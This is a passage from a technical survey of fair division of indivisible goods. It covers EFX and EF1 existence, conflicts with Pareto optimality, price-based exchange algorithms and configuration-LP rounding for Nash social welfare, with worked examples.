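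With additive values, the existence of EFX allocations is still open for four or more agents, and the best general guarantee is about 0.618-EFX. For four agents, an EFX allocation exists if one good stays unallocated. In *EF2X Exists for Four Agents*, Ashuri, Gkatzelis and Sgouritsa prove that all the goods can be allocated if envy only has to vanish after removing any two goods from the envied bundle. In *Existence of EFX Allocations*, Epoch AI asks for a counterexample and treats the June 2026 discovery that EFX can fail for additive chores as some evidence that one exists.

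### When fairness rules out efficiency

Even where an EFX allocation exists, all of them may be wasteful. Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, proved this in October 2026 for additive values that are all positive:

| | x | y | a | b | c | d | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
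| Agent 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If x or y shared a bundle with another good, everyone else would need a bundle she values at least as much as that good alone. The six other goods are worth only 11 in total to each agent, which is too little, so in every EFX allocation x and y are alone in their bundles. One such allocation gives x to agent 1, y to agent 2, goods c, d and p to agent 3, and goods a, b and q to agent 4, for values of 7, 7, 8 and 6. If agent 2 got b, c and q instead, agent 3 got y and p, and agent 4 got a and d, agent 2's value would rise to 8 and no one else's would change. But then agent 4 would value y alone at 7 and her own bundle at 6, which violates EFX. Similar trades improve every other EFX allocation.

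A modified instance shows that PO cannot always be combined with an EFX guarantee above two thirds. Nobody knows whether some smaller constant always works. If every value is one of two fixed positive numbers, EFX is compatible even with fPO, according to *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026).

EF1 and PO always go together for additive values, and methods based on prices can even add fPO. Caragiannis and colleagues left open whether EF1 and PO are compatible for submodular values. Two groups independently showed in 2026 that they are not. The smaller example, by Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar (2026), in *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity*, has two agents and six goods. The value of a bundle is the number of features, out of seven, that its goods cover, and the agents differ only in how they see the last two goods:

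| Good | Features covered for agent 1 | Features covered for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| p₂ | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| p₃ | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| q | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| r | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4 |
| r′ | 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Only p₁ covers feature 1 and only p₂ covers feature 2, so an agent with all seven features has both goods, and the other agent has at most five features. The agents cannot both have six features, because each would need one of p₁ and p₂ and all of features 3 to 7, and whenever one agent has these, the remaining goods do not cover all of features 3 to 7. Every PO allocation therefore gives the agents values of 7 and 5, in either order.

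To reach 7 and 5, agent 1 must get p₁, p₂, p₃ and r′, and agent 2 must get q and r. Agent 2 values agent 1's bundle at 7, and each good in it covers a feature that the others miss, so removing any one leaves 6. She values her own bundle at 5, so the allocation is not EF1. The other PO allocation is not EF1 for the same reason, with the agents' roles reversed.

Fairness alone is easy to achieve here. If agent 1 gets p₁, p₃ and r and agent 2 gets the rest, their values are 6 and 5, and neither envies the other. This allocation is wasteful only because agent 1 could get a value of 7 without any loss to agent 2.

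*When One Good Is Not Enough* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives an example with two agents and eight goods in which the conflict is sharper. Every EF1 allocation gives each agent four goods, but for each such allocation there is another, giving one agent three goods and the other five, that makes both strictly better off. *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (Teh, 2026) adjusts this example so that every good always adds some value, and proves that under this condition two agents with at most seven goods always have an allocation that is both EF1 and PO.

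For submodular values, an allocation that is both EF1 and PO may not exist, so algorithms, with or without prices, must settle for a weaker guarantee. For two agents, Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar prove that PO is always compatible with two thirds of EF1, meaning that each agent values her own bundle at least two thirds as much as the other's after some good is removed from the other's bundle. No fraction above three quarters is always possible. For three agents, it is NP-hard to decide whether an EF1 and PO allocation exists.

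Some kinds of submodular values do allow both EF1 and PO. Suppose all agents agree on a weight for each good, but each agent can use only certain combinations, for example one coat and one hat, and values her bundle at the weight of the heaviest such combination in it. Mackenzie and Suzuki prove that an EF1 and PO allocation always exists when the usable combinations form a matroid, a structure that generalises such limits. They also give an instance of this kind in which no EF1 allocation is fPO. Market methods typically produce only fPO allocations, and any method with that restriction cannot find an EF1 allocation in this instance.

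## Exchanging whole goods under market prices

With additive values, market prices can lead to an EF1 allocation without splitting any good. A Fisher market has fixed budgets and divisible goods, but Barman and colleagues keep every good whole and set each agent's budget to the cost of her bundle. The allocation is fPO as long as agents hold only MBB goods, so the remaining task is to make the bundles cost roughly the same. Their algorithm passes goods from agent to agent and raises some of the prices when that no longer helps.

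### Price envy-freeness up to one good

An allocation is price envy-free up to one good (pEF1) if every agent's bundle costs at least as much as any other agent's bundle without its most expensive good. To check this, it is enough to compare the cost of the cheapest bundle with the most that any bundle would cost without its most expensive good.

If an allocation is pEF1 and gives agents only MBB goods, it is both EF1 and fPO. Let p(S) be the total price of a set of goods S, let αᵢ be the value per dollar that agent i gets from her MBB goods, and let g be the most expensive good in agent k's bundle. Then

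vᵢ(Aᵢ) = αᵢ p(Aᵢ) ≥ αᵢ p(Aₖ without g) ≥ vᵢ(Aₖ without g).

The equality holds because agent i has only MBB goods. The first inequality is the pEF1 condition, and the second holds because no good gives her more than αᵢ in value per dollar. Together they show that the allocation is EF1. It is also fPO because every agent holds only MBB goods.

### Passing goods along paths

The algorithm starts by giving each good to an agent who values it most and setting its price to that value. Every agent then gets a value of 1 per dollar from her own goods and at most 1 from any others, so she holds only maximum bang-per-buck (MBB) goods. This allocation maximises total value but can be very unequal.

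In the running example, the starting prices are $15, $2, $1, $1 and $1. Some agents tie for the highest value, so suppose that agent 2 gets good 1, agent 4 gets good 2 and agent 3 gets the three small goods. Agent 1 has nothing, so she is the least spender, the agent whose bundle costs least.

Agent 1's only MBB good is good 1, which agent 2 holds. Good 2 is also an MBB good for agent 2, and agent 4 holds it. The small goods are MBB goods for agent 4, and agent 3 holds them. These links form an alternating path from agent 1 through agents 2 and 4 to agent 3. Goods can move back along it, one agent at a time, with each agent receiving only goods that are MBB for her.

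The algorithm checks the agents on such paths, starting with those closest to the least spender. It looks for an agent who could give up the good that links her to the path and still have a bundle that costs more than the least spender's. It moves that good one step back along the path and then starts the search again. Here agent 2 would have nothing left without good 1, and agent 4 would have nothing left without good 2, but agent 3 would still have $2 worth of goods without good 3. Three transfers follow:

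| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | good 1 ($15) | goods 3, 4 and 5 ($3) | good 2 ($2) |
| Agent 3 gives good 3 to agent 4 | nothing | good 1 ($15) | goods 4 and 5 ($2) | goods 2 and 3 ($3) |
| Agent 4 gives good 2 to agent 2 | nothing | goods 1 and 2 ($17) | goods 4 and 5 ($2) | good 3 ($1) |
| Agent 2 gives good 1 to agent 1 | good 1 ($15) | good 2 ($2) | goods 4 and 5 ($2) | good 3 ($1) |

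The cheapest bundle now costs $1, and agent 3's bundle would also cost $1 without one of its goods. The allocation is therefore pEF1, and the algorithm stops, having found an MNW allocation without changing any price.

The starting allocation was already EF1 and fPO, although its Nash welfare was zero. Agent 1 wants only good 1, so her envy disappears if we remove it from agent 2's bundle. The allocation was not pEF1 because agent 1's bundle cost nothing, while agent 3's would still have cost $2 after we removed a good. When all prices are positive and some bundle costs nothing, pEF1 allows each of the other bundles at most one good, which is impossible if there are at least as many goods as agents. So pEF1 rules out a Nash welfare of zero in these cases, although EF1 does not.

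Some instances have no such outcome. In the running example without good 2, for instance, agents 1 and 2 both want only good 1. The algorithm therefore requires Hall's condition, which holds when every group of agents together values at least as many goods as the group has members. If an instance violates this condition, a polynomial-time preprocessing step reduces it to a smaller instance that satisfies it.

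### Raising prices

Sometimes nobody on the least spender's paths has a good to spare. The agents on these paths, including the least spender, then hold all of one another's MBB goods. The algorithm raises the prices of everything they hold by a common factor, so each of them still holds only MBB goods. Agents outside the group are unaffected, since only goods that they don't hold become more expensive. The prices stop rising when one of these things happens:

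- A good outside the group becomes an MBB good for someone inside it, which extends a path.
- The allocation becomes pEF1.
- Another agent becomes the least spender.

The algorithm has to raise a price in the earlier instance where the MNW allocation is not fPO. Agent 1 values the three goods at 4, 3 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 3, 2 and 2. Agent 1 starts with goods 1 and 2, which cost $4 and $3, and agent 2 starts with good 3, which costs $2. Without good 1, agent 1's bundle would still cost $3, more than agent 2's $2 bundle, so the allocation is not pEF1. But agent 2 gets a value of 1 per dollar from good 3 and only 0.75 from good 1, so there is no path from her to agent 1.

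The algorithm raises the price of good 3 to $2.67. Agent 2 now gets 0.75 units of value per dollar from good 3, the same as from good 1, which creates a path. Agent 1 can give up good 1 and still have $3 worth of goods, more than agent 2's $2.67, so good 1 moves to agent 2. Agent 2's bundle then costs $6.67, or $2.67 without good 1, and agent 1's costs $3, so the allocation is pEF1.

The algorithm can never stop at the MNW allocation, because no prices support it.

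### Why the algorithm stops

Price rises could in principle become smaller and smaller, which would make their number hard to bound. To prevent this, Barman and colleagues first round every positive value up to a power of 1 + ε, for some small ε. This changes the values but leaves every good whole. Equal values stay equal, so for small ε the runs above take the same steps.

The starting prices are then powers of 1 + ε too, and so are the ratios that determine how far prices rise. Every price rise, except possibly the last, is therefore by a factor of at least 1 + ε. The algorithm also ignores small differences in cost, so an agent gives up a good only if her remaining goods cost more than 1 + ε times the least spender's bundle.

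The argument for the running time follows the cost of the least spender's bundle:

1. This cost never falls. The least spender loses no goods, and any agent who gives one up still has a more expensive bundle than hers.
2. Suppose the same agent is the least spender at two different price rises. The first rise increased the cost of her bundle by a factor of at least 1 + ε. If she has given up goods since, the ones she kept cost more than 1 + ε times the least spender's bundle at that time. Either way, her bundle costs at least 1 + ε times as much at the second rise as it did just before the first.
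3. At any price rise, the least spender's bundle costs at most mU, where U is the largest value. Starting from a cost of 1, which they show one can assume, each agent can be the least spender at only about log(mU)/log(1 + ε) price rises.

There are therefore at most n log(mU)/log(1 + ε) price rises. Between two consecutive rises, the least spender may change repeatedly. Each time an agent becomes the least spender again, she has either gained a good without losing any or raised the cost of her bundle by a factor of at least 1 + ε. She can gain goods without losing any at most m times in a row, so the number of these changes is also polynomial. The running time is polynomial in m, n, 1/ε and log U.

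### From approximate to exact guarantees

For a fixed ε, such as 1/100, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and its output is approximately fair and efficient for the original values. Each agent values any other agent's bundle, after the removal of some single good, at no more than 1 + 7ε times their own. No other allocation raises every agent's value by a factor of at least 1 + ε and some agent's by more.

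If the original values are whole numbers, a small enough ε makes both guarantees exact. With ε = 1/(14m³U⁴), approximate EF1 means that an agent values another's reduced bundle at most half a unit more than its own. This difference is a whole number, so it must be zero or less, and the allocation is EF1. A similar argument shows that it is PO.

This precision makes the algorithm pseudo-polynomial, since 1/ε grows with the fourth power of the largest value. In the running example, ε would be about one in 89 million and the bound on price rises about 1.5 billion, although the run above needed none. If no value exceeds some constant, as when people rate goods from 1 to 5, the algorithm finds an allocation that is EF1 and PO in polynomial time. Maximising Nash welfare remains APX-hard even with such values.

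The output is fPO for the rounded values, but this argument proves only PO for the original ones, because a small gain from trading fractions of goods can disappear when values are rounded. In the two-agent instance, agent 1 values good 2 three quarters as much as good 1, and agent 2 values good 1 one and a half times as much as good 2. In the MNW allocation, agent 1 holds good 1 and agent 2 holds good 2. Both can gain by trading fractions of these goods because the product of the two ratios, 9/8, is more than 1. With n agents, a mutually beneficial trade may require a cycle through all of them, and the product of the n ratios can exceed 1 by as little as 1/Uⁿ. Detecting every such trade may therefore require an ε that is exponentially small in n.

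Barman and colleagues nevertheless prove that an EF1 and fPO allocation always exists. They consider runs of the algorithm with smaller and smaller ε. There are only finitely many allocations, so the algorithm outputs one of them infinitely often. If we scale the prices in those runs so that the highest is 1, some subsequence converges, and at the limiting prices every agent in this allocation holds only MBB goods for the original values. The proof doesn't show how small ε has to be.

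An EF1 and fPO allocation always exists, and a computer can quickly check whether a proposed allocation has both properties. Finding one therefore cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt. The same holds for finding an EF1 and PO allocation, since every fPO allocation is PO. So researchers are unlikely to rule out a fast algorithm for either problem by proving NP-hardness, the usual method.

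### Prices as common values

The exchange algorithm also approximates the maximum Nash welfare to within a factor of about 1.45, which improved on the ratio of 2 from rounding the capped equilibrium. If we rescale the values as in that analysis, each agent values her own bundle at exactly its price and any other bundle at no more than its price. The algorithm's Nash welfare is therefore the geometric mean of its bundles' prices, and the maximum Nash welfare is at most the largest geometric mean of bundle prices in any allocation.

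We can now treat the prices as values that all the agents share. Under these values, pEF1 is the same as EF1, so we only need to prove that when all agents have the same additive values, every EF1 allocation has a Nash welfare within a factor of e^(1/e), or about 1.445, of the maximum.

Barman and colleagues prove it by comparing the allocation with one in which most of the goods are divisible, but the bound used for the capped market gives a shorter proof. We scale the values so that the least valuable bundle in the EF1 allocation is worth 1. We then choose a cap c so that the goods are worth cn in total when each counts for at most c. Every bundle is still worth at least 1 when each good counts for at most 1, so c is at least 1. We call a good large if it is worth more than c.

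1. By the same argument as for the capped market, the product of the values in any allocation is at most cⁿ multiplied by v/c for every large good, where v is the good's value.
2. In the EF1 allocation, a bundle without its best good is worth at most 1, so no bundle has two large goods. A bundle with a large good is worth at least as much as that good, so it loses nothing compared with the bound.
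3. A bundle without a large good is worth some amount b between 1 and c + 1, and loses a factor of c/b compared with the bound. Because the logarithm is concave, log(c/b) ≤ (c + 1 − b) × (log c)/c.
4. Suppose h bundles have a large good. With the cap, each is worth at most c + 1, so the other n − h bundles are worth at least cn − h(c + 1) in total. Adding up c + 1 − b over these other bundles therefore gives at most (n − h)(c + 1) − cn + h(c + 1) = n.
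5. The logarithms of the losses add up to at most n(log c)/c. The geometric mean therefore loses a factor of at most c^(1/c), which is largest at c = e.

Suppose three agents agree that two goods are worth 100 each and three others are worth 1 each. If each agent gets a small good and two of them also get a large one, the allocation is EF1 and the values are 101, 101 and 1. If the agent without a large good gets all the small ones instead, the values are 100, 100 and 3. The geometric mean of the values is 1.43 times as high in the second allocation, and this ratio approaches 3^(1/3), or 1.442, as the large goods become more valuable. The exchange algorithm could stop at the first allocation, since it is pEF1.

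To run in polynomial time, the algorithm uses ε = 1/300, which raises the ratio slightly, to about 1.45. The allocation is then only approximately EF1 and PO for the original values.

### The cost in maximin shares

Any EF1 allocation gives each agent at least 1/n of her maximin share. She values each of the other n − 1 agents' bundles no more than her own once some single good is removed from it. She therefore values all the goods except these n − 1 at no more than n times her own bundle. However she divides the goods into n bundles, at least one bundle contains none of the n − 1 removed goods, so her maximin share is at most n times the value of her own bundle.

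For two agents, this fraction is half, and no method that always produces fPO allocations can guarantee more, as the following values show:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 |

Giving agent 1 goods 1 and 3 and agent 2 good 2 gives each agent her full maximin share. This allocation is PO but not fPO, because both agents would gain if agent 1 traded good 3 for half of good 2. If agent 2 had goods 1 and 3 instead, both would gain if she traded good 1 for half of good 2. In every fPO allocation, one agent therefore gets at most a single small good, worth no more than 1.1 to her. This is 55% of her maximin share, and the percentage approaches 50% as the agents' values for the small goods become more similar. The MNW allocation gives both agents their full shares.

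### Working with the original values

In 2021, Garg and Murhekar announced a pseudo-polynomial algorithm that finds EF1 and fPO allocations without rounding the values. *Computing Pareto-Optimal and Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Garg and Murhekar, 2022) is the full version. The algorithm raises the prices around all the least spenders at once, and they measure its progress by the number of different values an agent's bundle can have. If each agent assigns at most k different values to the goods, this number is at most (m + 1)ᵏ, because a bundle's value depends only on how many goods it contains at each value. They concluded that the algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed k.

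Mahara (2024), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Fair and Efficient Allocation*, found an error in the proof. One step assumes that a run of iterations contains at most n price rises, because each rise brings one more of the n agents within reach of the least spenders. But a transfer between two price rises can put an agent out of reach again, so the bound does not follow. Mahara therefore considers it unresolved whether a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for EF1 and fPO exists. The result for a fixed number of different values comes from the same analysis, so it probably needs the same repair. The survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) still lists the pseudo-polynomial result without mentioning the objection.

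Mahara gives a different algorithm that finds an EF1 and fPO allocation in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. It adds the agents one by one. Each new agent brings the goods that she values and no earlier agent does, priced low enough that they are her MBB goods and no earlier agent's bundle costs less than hers. The outcome is then pEF1 except that the new agent's bundle may cost too little. Every later step preserves this property, so she remains the only least spender until the allocation is pEF1.

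In the running example, agent 1 brings good 1, agent 2 brings good 2 and agent 3 brings the small goods. After each of these arrivals the outcome is already pEF1. Agent 4 brings nothing, since the others want all the goods she wants. Her MBB goods at the current prices are the small ones, so agent 3 gives her one of them. This single transfer produces the MNW allocation.

The algorithm can also move several goods at once. Otherwise, an agent in the middle of a path could end up with too much and break pEF1 for the earlier agents. In the earlier run with three transfers, agent 2 briefly held goods 1 and 2. Mahara's rules would merge the last two transfers, so agent 2 would receive good 2 from agent 4 and give good 1 to agent 1 at the same time.

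To prove that the process ends, Mahara keeps a list of numbers. The first is how many goods the newcomer holds, the next is how many the agents one link away from her hold, and so on for longer paths. The last is the number of agents whose bundles would cost the most after losing their most expensive good. Every step either completes the stage or raises the list in dictionary order, meaning that the first number to change goes up. When agent k joins, there are at most

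(k − 1) × (m + k)! / (m! k!)

possible lists, whatever the agents' values are.

The bound on the last stage is 378 steps for four agents and five goods, and about 10^26 for the ten siblings with 1,400 goods. It is polynomial in m only if the number of agents is fixed. Actual runs may be much shorter, and Mahara leaves open whether any instance makes the algorithm slow.

By the identical-values lemma, the allocation's Nash welfare is also within a factor of e^(1/e) of the maximum. Other algorithms get arbitrarily close to the maximum when the number of agents is fixed, but they do not guarantee exact EF1 and fPO.

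As of November 2026, it appeared to be unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for an arbitrary number of agents, even if the allocation only has to be EF1 and PO. *Fair and Efficient Balanced Allocation for Indivisible Goods* (Kawase and Mahara, 2026) described the question as open in March, and Teh listed no general algorithm in July.

### Stronger fairness and equal numbers of goods

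If full envy-freeness replaces EF1, a suitable allocation may not exist, so an algorithm must decide whether one does. *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) shows that this takes polynomial time if the number of agents and the number of different values are both fixed. Dynamic programming can then list every combination of values that the agents can have for one another's bundles. If either number can grow, this list may become too long.

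Exchanges that keep the allocation PO cannot always reach EFX either, because the instance of Mahabadi and colleagues has no allocation that is both EFX and PO. Plaut and Roughgarden had shown that such an allocation exists when all values are positive and there are two agents, or when all agents have identical values. If every value is one of two fixed positive numbers, another algorithm by Garg and Murhekar finds an allocation that is both EFX and fPO in polynomial time.

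Some divisions also require everyone to get the same number of goods, as when sports teams draft new players. Round robin still guarantees EF1, but Kawase and Mahara show that maximising Nash welfare under this constraint does not. Suppose two agents must get two goods each:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 22 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

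Giving agent 1 goods 1 and 2 yields the largest product, 20 × 14 = 280. She values the other bundle at 21 even without good 4, so the allocation is not EF1. Without the balance constraint, moving a single good to her would raise the product, but here she would have to give one up in return. The only balanced allocation that is EF1 and fPO gives her goods 1 and 3, with a product of 31 × 9 = 279.

Prices alone no longer determine an agent's choices, because each good also takes up one of her limited places. Linear programming duality therefore gives each agent i a number qᵢ, the worth of one of her places, as well as a price pⱼ for each good j. Her value for each good in her bundle, times a fixed weight, equals qᵢ + pⱼ, and for any other good it is at most that. All bundles contain the same number of goods, so qᵢ contributes the same amount to both when she compares her bundle with another,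 and pEF1 still implies EF1 as long as no qᵢ is negative.

Kawase and Mahara use this to find balanced EF1 and fPO allocations in polynomial time in two cases. In the first, each agent assigns one of two values to every good, and these values may differ between agents. In the second, the agents form at most two groups with identical valuations within each group, and the algorithm gradually changes the groups' weights until the allocation is EF1.

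The balanced problem is at least as hard as the ordinary one. We can add enough worthless goods to any instance that every division of the original goods extends to one with equal-sized bundles. A polynomial-time algorithm for the balanced problem would therefore also find EF1 and fPO allocations when balance is not required.

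## Rounding the configuration linear programme

For additive values, exchanging whole goods under prices gives a ratio of e^(1/e), about 1.445, which no algorithm improved on for eight years. In July 2026, rounding gave a better ratio, starting from the configuration linear programme, a relaxation tighter than the capped market. *A Note on Approximating Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Additive Valuations* (Feng and Li, 2024) had introduced this relaxation for agents with unequal weights.

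### One variable for each agent and bundle

The Eisenberg-Gale programme has a variable for each agent's share of each good. The configuration programme has a variable yᵢ(S) for each agent i and each bundle S, which is the weight it puts on giving her exactly that bundle. With equal weights for the agents, the programme is:

- maximise Σᵢ Σ_S yᵢ(S) log vᵢ(S)
- subject to Σ_S yᵢ(S) = 1 for every agent i,
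- for every good j, the variables of all bundles that contain j add up to at most 1,
- yᵢ(S) ≥ 0 for every agent i and bundle S.

The objective is linear because log vᵢ(S) is constant for each bundle S. An integral allocation corresponds to a solution in which each agent has a single bundle with weight 1. Dividing the optimum by n and exponentiating therefore gives an upper bound on the Nash welfare of every integral allocation.

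The Eisenberg-Gale programme takes the logarithm of an agent's average value, whereas the configuration programme averages the logarithms of the values of whole bundles. In the earlier example, two identical agents divide ten goods worth 1 each and one worth 2,048. The Eisenberg-Gale programme gives each agent half of everything, for a value of 1,029. In the configuration programme, an agent can get half of the large good only by placing half of its weight on bundles that contain it. If the other half goes on the bundle of ten small goods, the average logarithm is ½ log 2,048 + ½ log 10. The bound is therefore √20,480, about 143. Giving one agent the large good and the other the ten small ones achieves this bound.

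In the running example, the bound also equals the true optimum:

1. Agent 1 has a value of 0, and so a logarithm of minus infinity, for every bundle without good 1. All her weight must go on bundles that contain it, and these use it up.
2. Agent 2 then needs good 2 in every one of her bundles, which are worth 2.
3. Agents 3 and 4 share three small goods. Each of their bundles needs at least one, and the third good can turn bundles of one into bundles of two with a total weight of 1. That adds log 2, however they split it.

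The total is log 2 + log 2 = log 4, so the bound is 4^(1/4), or 1.414. The capped market gave 1.457 because agents 3 and 4 could each have one and a half small goods, contributing log 2.25 between them instead of log 2. The Eisenberg-Gale bound was 2.54.

### Solving a programme of exponential size

Four agents and five goods need only 128 variables, counting empty bundles, but ten siblings with 1,400 goods would need 10 × 2^1400. Feng and Li avoid writing the programme down by working with its dual, which has a number αⱼ for each good, a number βᵢ for each agent and one constraint for each agent and bundle:

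βᵢ + Σ_{j in S} αⱼ ≥ log vᵢ(S).

The dual minimises the sum of all these numbers. The ellipsoid method can solve it without listing the constraints, given a procedure that takes any proposed numbers and finds a constraint they violate, if there is one. If we think of αⱼ as the price of good j, a violated constraint corresponds to a bundle whose value to some agent is high relative to its price. Finding one is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate. The procedure guesses the most valuable good in the bundle, discards anything worth more, and rounds the other values down to multiples of a small fraction of that good's value. Only about m²/ε different totals are then possible, and dynamic programming finds the cheapest bundle for each.

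After polynomially many steps, the violated constraints give a lower bound on the dual. Feng and Li then set every variable to zero except those for the bundles in these constraints, and solve the small programme that remains. This loses a factor of at most 1 + ε in Nash welfare.

### Rounding in groups

Weights matter when agents stand for groups of different sizes or have different entitlements. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the weighted Nash welfare of an allocation is the product of the values vᵢ(Aᵢ)^(wᵢ), and the configuration programme multiplies each agent's part of the objective by her weight. Feng and Li gave the first algorithm for additive values whose approximation ratio is constant for all weights. The best earlier ratio grew as the weights became more unequal. With 100 agents, one of whom has half the total weight, that ratio is about 126.

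Their rounding adapts a method that David Shmoys and Éva Tardos devised for assigning jobs to machines:

1. For each agent, add up the weights of the bundles that contain each good. This gives her share xᵢⱼ of good j.
2. Sort her goods from most to least valuable to her, and cut the shares, in that order, into groups that each add up to one whole good. The last group may be smaller.
3. Write the resulting table of shares as an average of matchings. In each matching, every good goes to one group, every full group gets exactly one good, and an incomplete group gets at most one.
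4. Draw one of these matchings at random according to its weight in the average, or compute all of them and keep the best.

In the earlier instance, three agents all value two large goods at 100 each and three small goods at 1 each. One optimal solution gives each agent a weight of 1/3 on each large good alone and 1/3 on the bundle of three small goods, so she has a third of every good, or 5/3 goods in total. Her first group contains her thirds of the two large goods and of one small good, and her second contains her thirds of the other two small goods. In one possible set of matchings, every matching gives one of these other two small goods to each of the two agents who have large ones. The exchange algorithm could also stop at this allocation, which loses a factor of 1.43. Keeping the best matching in the set therefore doesn't help.

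To prove that the loss never exceeds e^(1/e), Feng and Li look at one agent at a time and compare two ways of dividing goods among copies of her:

1. Take a large number Δ of copies of agent i, and Δxᵢⱼ copies of each good j.
2. The programme's solution divides these goods by giving the bundle S to Δyᵢ(S) of the copies.
3. The rounding gives another division of the same goods. If agent i gets S with probability p, then Δp copies receive S.
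4. The rounded division is EF1 by the same argument as for round robin, with groups in place of rounds.
5. The copies have identical values, so by the lemma of Barman and colleagues this division has a Nash welfare within a factor of e^(1/e) of the best.

The expected logarithm of agent i's value is therefore at most 1/e below her unweighted term in the programme's objective. Because the weights sum to 1, the weighted total loss is also at most 1/e, whatever the weights are. The ratio is e^(1/e) + ε, where ε covers the error in solving the programme.

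### A smaller programme

The ellipsoid method is slow in practice. *New Convex Programming Technique for Nash Social Welfare and Scheduling* (Feng, Hu and Li, 2026) gives a programme of polynomial size that achieves the same guarantee with the same rounding. For each agent, the programme treats her shares of the most valuable goods, up to a total of one unit, as indivisible and the rest as divisible. Each of her bundles gets one indivisible good, and the divisible part then goes to the least valuable bundles first, raising them to a common value.

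In the example with 100s and 1s, an agent's indivisible unit consists of two thirds of a large good and one third of a small one. The liquid is worth ⅔ in total. Pouring it over the third of her weight that has only a small good raises the value there from 1 to 3, so the programme counts ⅔ log 100 + ⅓ log 3, as the configuration programme does. In the running example, agents 3 and 4 can each have one whole small good and half a good's worth of liquid. Each then counts as having 1.5, and the bound is 1.457, the same as in the capped market.

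Feng and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, their programme always has the same optimal value as the capped market's. Their rounding loses at most a factor of e^(1/e), and Cole and colleagues had shown that the capped programme's integrality gap is at least that large, so the gap is exactly e^(1/e). The new programme also handles unequal weights, which the capped market does not. A linear programme of polynomial size approximates it to any desired accuracy, so standard solvers can be used directly.

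### Below e^(1/e) for equal weights

Viswanathan first asked when Feng and Li's rounding loses a factor of e^(1/e). Suppose an agent's shares of large goods total 1 − q, and all her other goods are worth much less. The programme can put her small goods only in the bundles that contain no large good, which have total weight q. The rounding spreads the small goods over all outcomes, so when she gets no large good she may receive only a fraction q of the value the programme counted for those bundles. Her expected loss is then a factor of (1/q)^q. In the three-agent example, q is 1/3 and the factor is 1.44. The factor is largest at q = 1/e, where it equals e^(1/e).

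Viswanathan calls an agent well-behaved if her shares are close to this worst case, with large goods that add up to about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. The proof has three cases:

1. If a constant fraction of the agents are far from well-behaved, the rounding loses less than e^(1/e) on each of them, and the overall ratio is already better.
2. If nearly all agents are well-behaved but many goods are large for some agents and small for others, the algorithm first moves shares of these goods to the agents for whom they are large. The agents who give them up lose little.
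3. Otherwise, most goods are large for most agents or small for most agents, and the algorithm rounds the large goods before the small ones.

In the last case, the algorithm uses dependent rounding, which gives each agent a large good with probability equal to her share but makes the draws negatively correlated. Agents who get a large good pass their shares of small goods to agents who do not. Because of the negative correlation, an agent without a large good can expect enough others to have one and pass on their shares of small goods. Feng and Li's method then rounds the new shares.

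In the three-agent example, the two agents with large goods give up two thirds of each small good. Under the simplified rule in Viswanathan's overview, this raises the third agent's share of each small good from 1/3 to 5/9, for a total of 5/3 small goods. She then always gets one small good and gets a second with probability 2/3, whereas before she could get only one every time.

In general, a good may be large for most agents but small for a few, and some agents may not be well-behaved. Earlier work on budgeted allocation, a related problem, could delete such agents and goods, but a single agent with nothing makes the Nash welfare zero. Viswanathan therefore uses "dependent partial rounding", which shifts shares of large goods until most agents have a total close to 0 or 1. Each agent then gives up small goods in proportion to the large goods she has.

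Round robin appears only in the analysis. The effect of changing an agent's shares on the expected logarithm of her value is hard to calculate directly. Viswanathan shows that in Feng and Li's comparison, we may assume that the copies of the agent divide their goods by taking turns to pick. Giving her a little more of a good then means adding some copies of that good to a round robin among identical agents, whose bundles are easy to describe.

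The theorem gives a ratio of e^(1/e) − c for some unspecified constant c > 0. The practical improvement may be tiny, but the result shows that the ratio can be reduced below e^(1/e) ≈ 1.445.

### Integrality gaps

With unequal weights, rounding the configuration programme cannot guarantee a factor better than e^(1/e). Bei, Feng and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Nash Social Welfare with Submodular Valuations*, using instances like the following. Each of three groups has one heavy agent, two light agents and three small goods, worth 1 each, that only the group wants. The three heavy agents also want two large goods of huge value. The light agents have weights close to 0, so their values hardly affect the objective, but each must still get something.

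In the best integral allocation, the two light agents in each group take two of its small goods. One heavy agent gets no large good and has a value of 1 from the small good left in her group. The programme can instead give every heavy agent a large good with weight 2/3 and all three of her group's small goods with weight 1/3. The light agents use the other two thirds of each small good, in bundles of one. The programme counts a heavy agent's bundle of three small goods as worth 3, and the gap is 3^(1/3), about 1.442. With more agents and goods in the right proportions, the gap approaches e^(1/e). If all nine agents had the same weight, the gap in this instance would disappear as the large goods grew more valuable, because both the programme and the best integral allocation would give the spare small goods to light agents.

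For equal weights, Viswanathan's ratio implies that the gap is less than e^(1/e), so the configuration programme is a stronger relaxation than the capped market. The best lower bound on the gap comes from an instance that Bei and colleagues draw as a square with an agent at each corner. Each side is a good worth 1 to the agents at its ends, and each diagonal is a good worth t to the agents at its ends. The programme gives every agent her diagonal half the time and her two sides the other half, which gives a bound of √(2t). In any integral allocation, the two agents without diagonals are neighbours and only one of them can get the side between them, so their goods are worth at most 2 and 1 instead of 2 and 2. As t grows, the gap approaches 2^(1/4), about 1.189.

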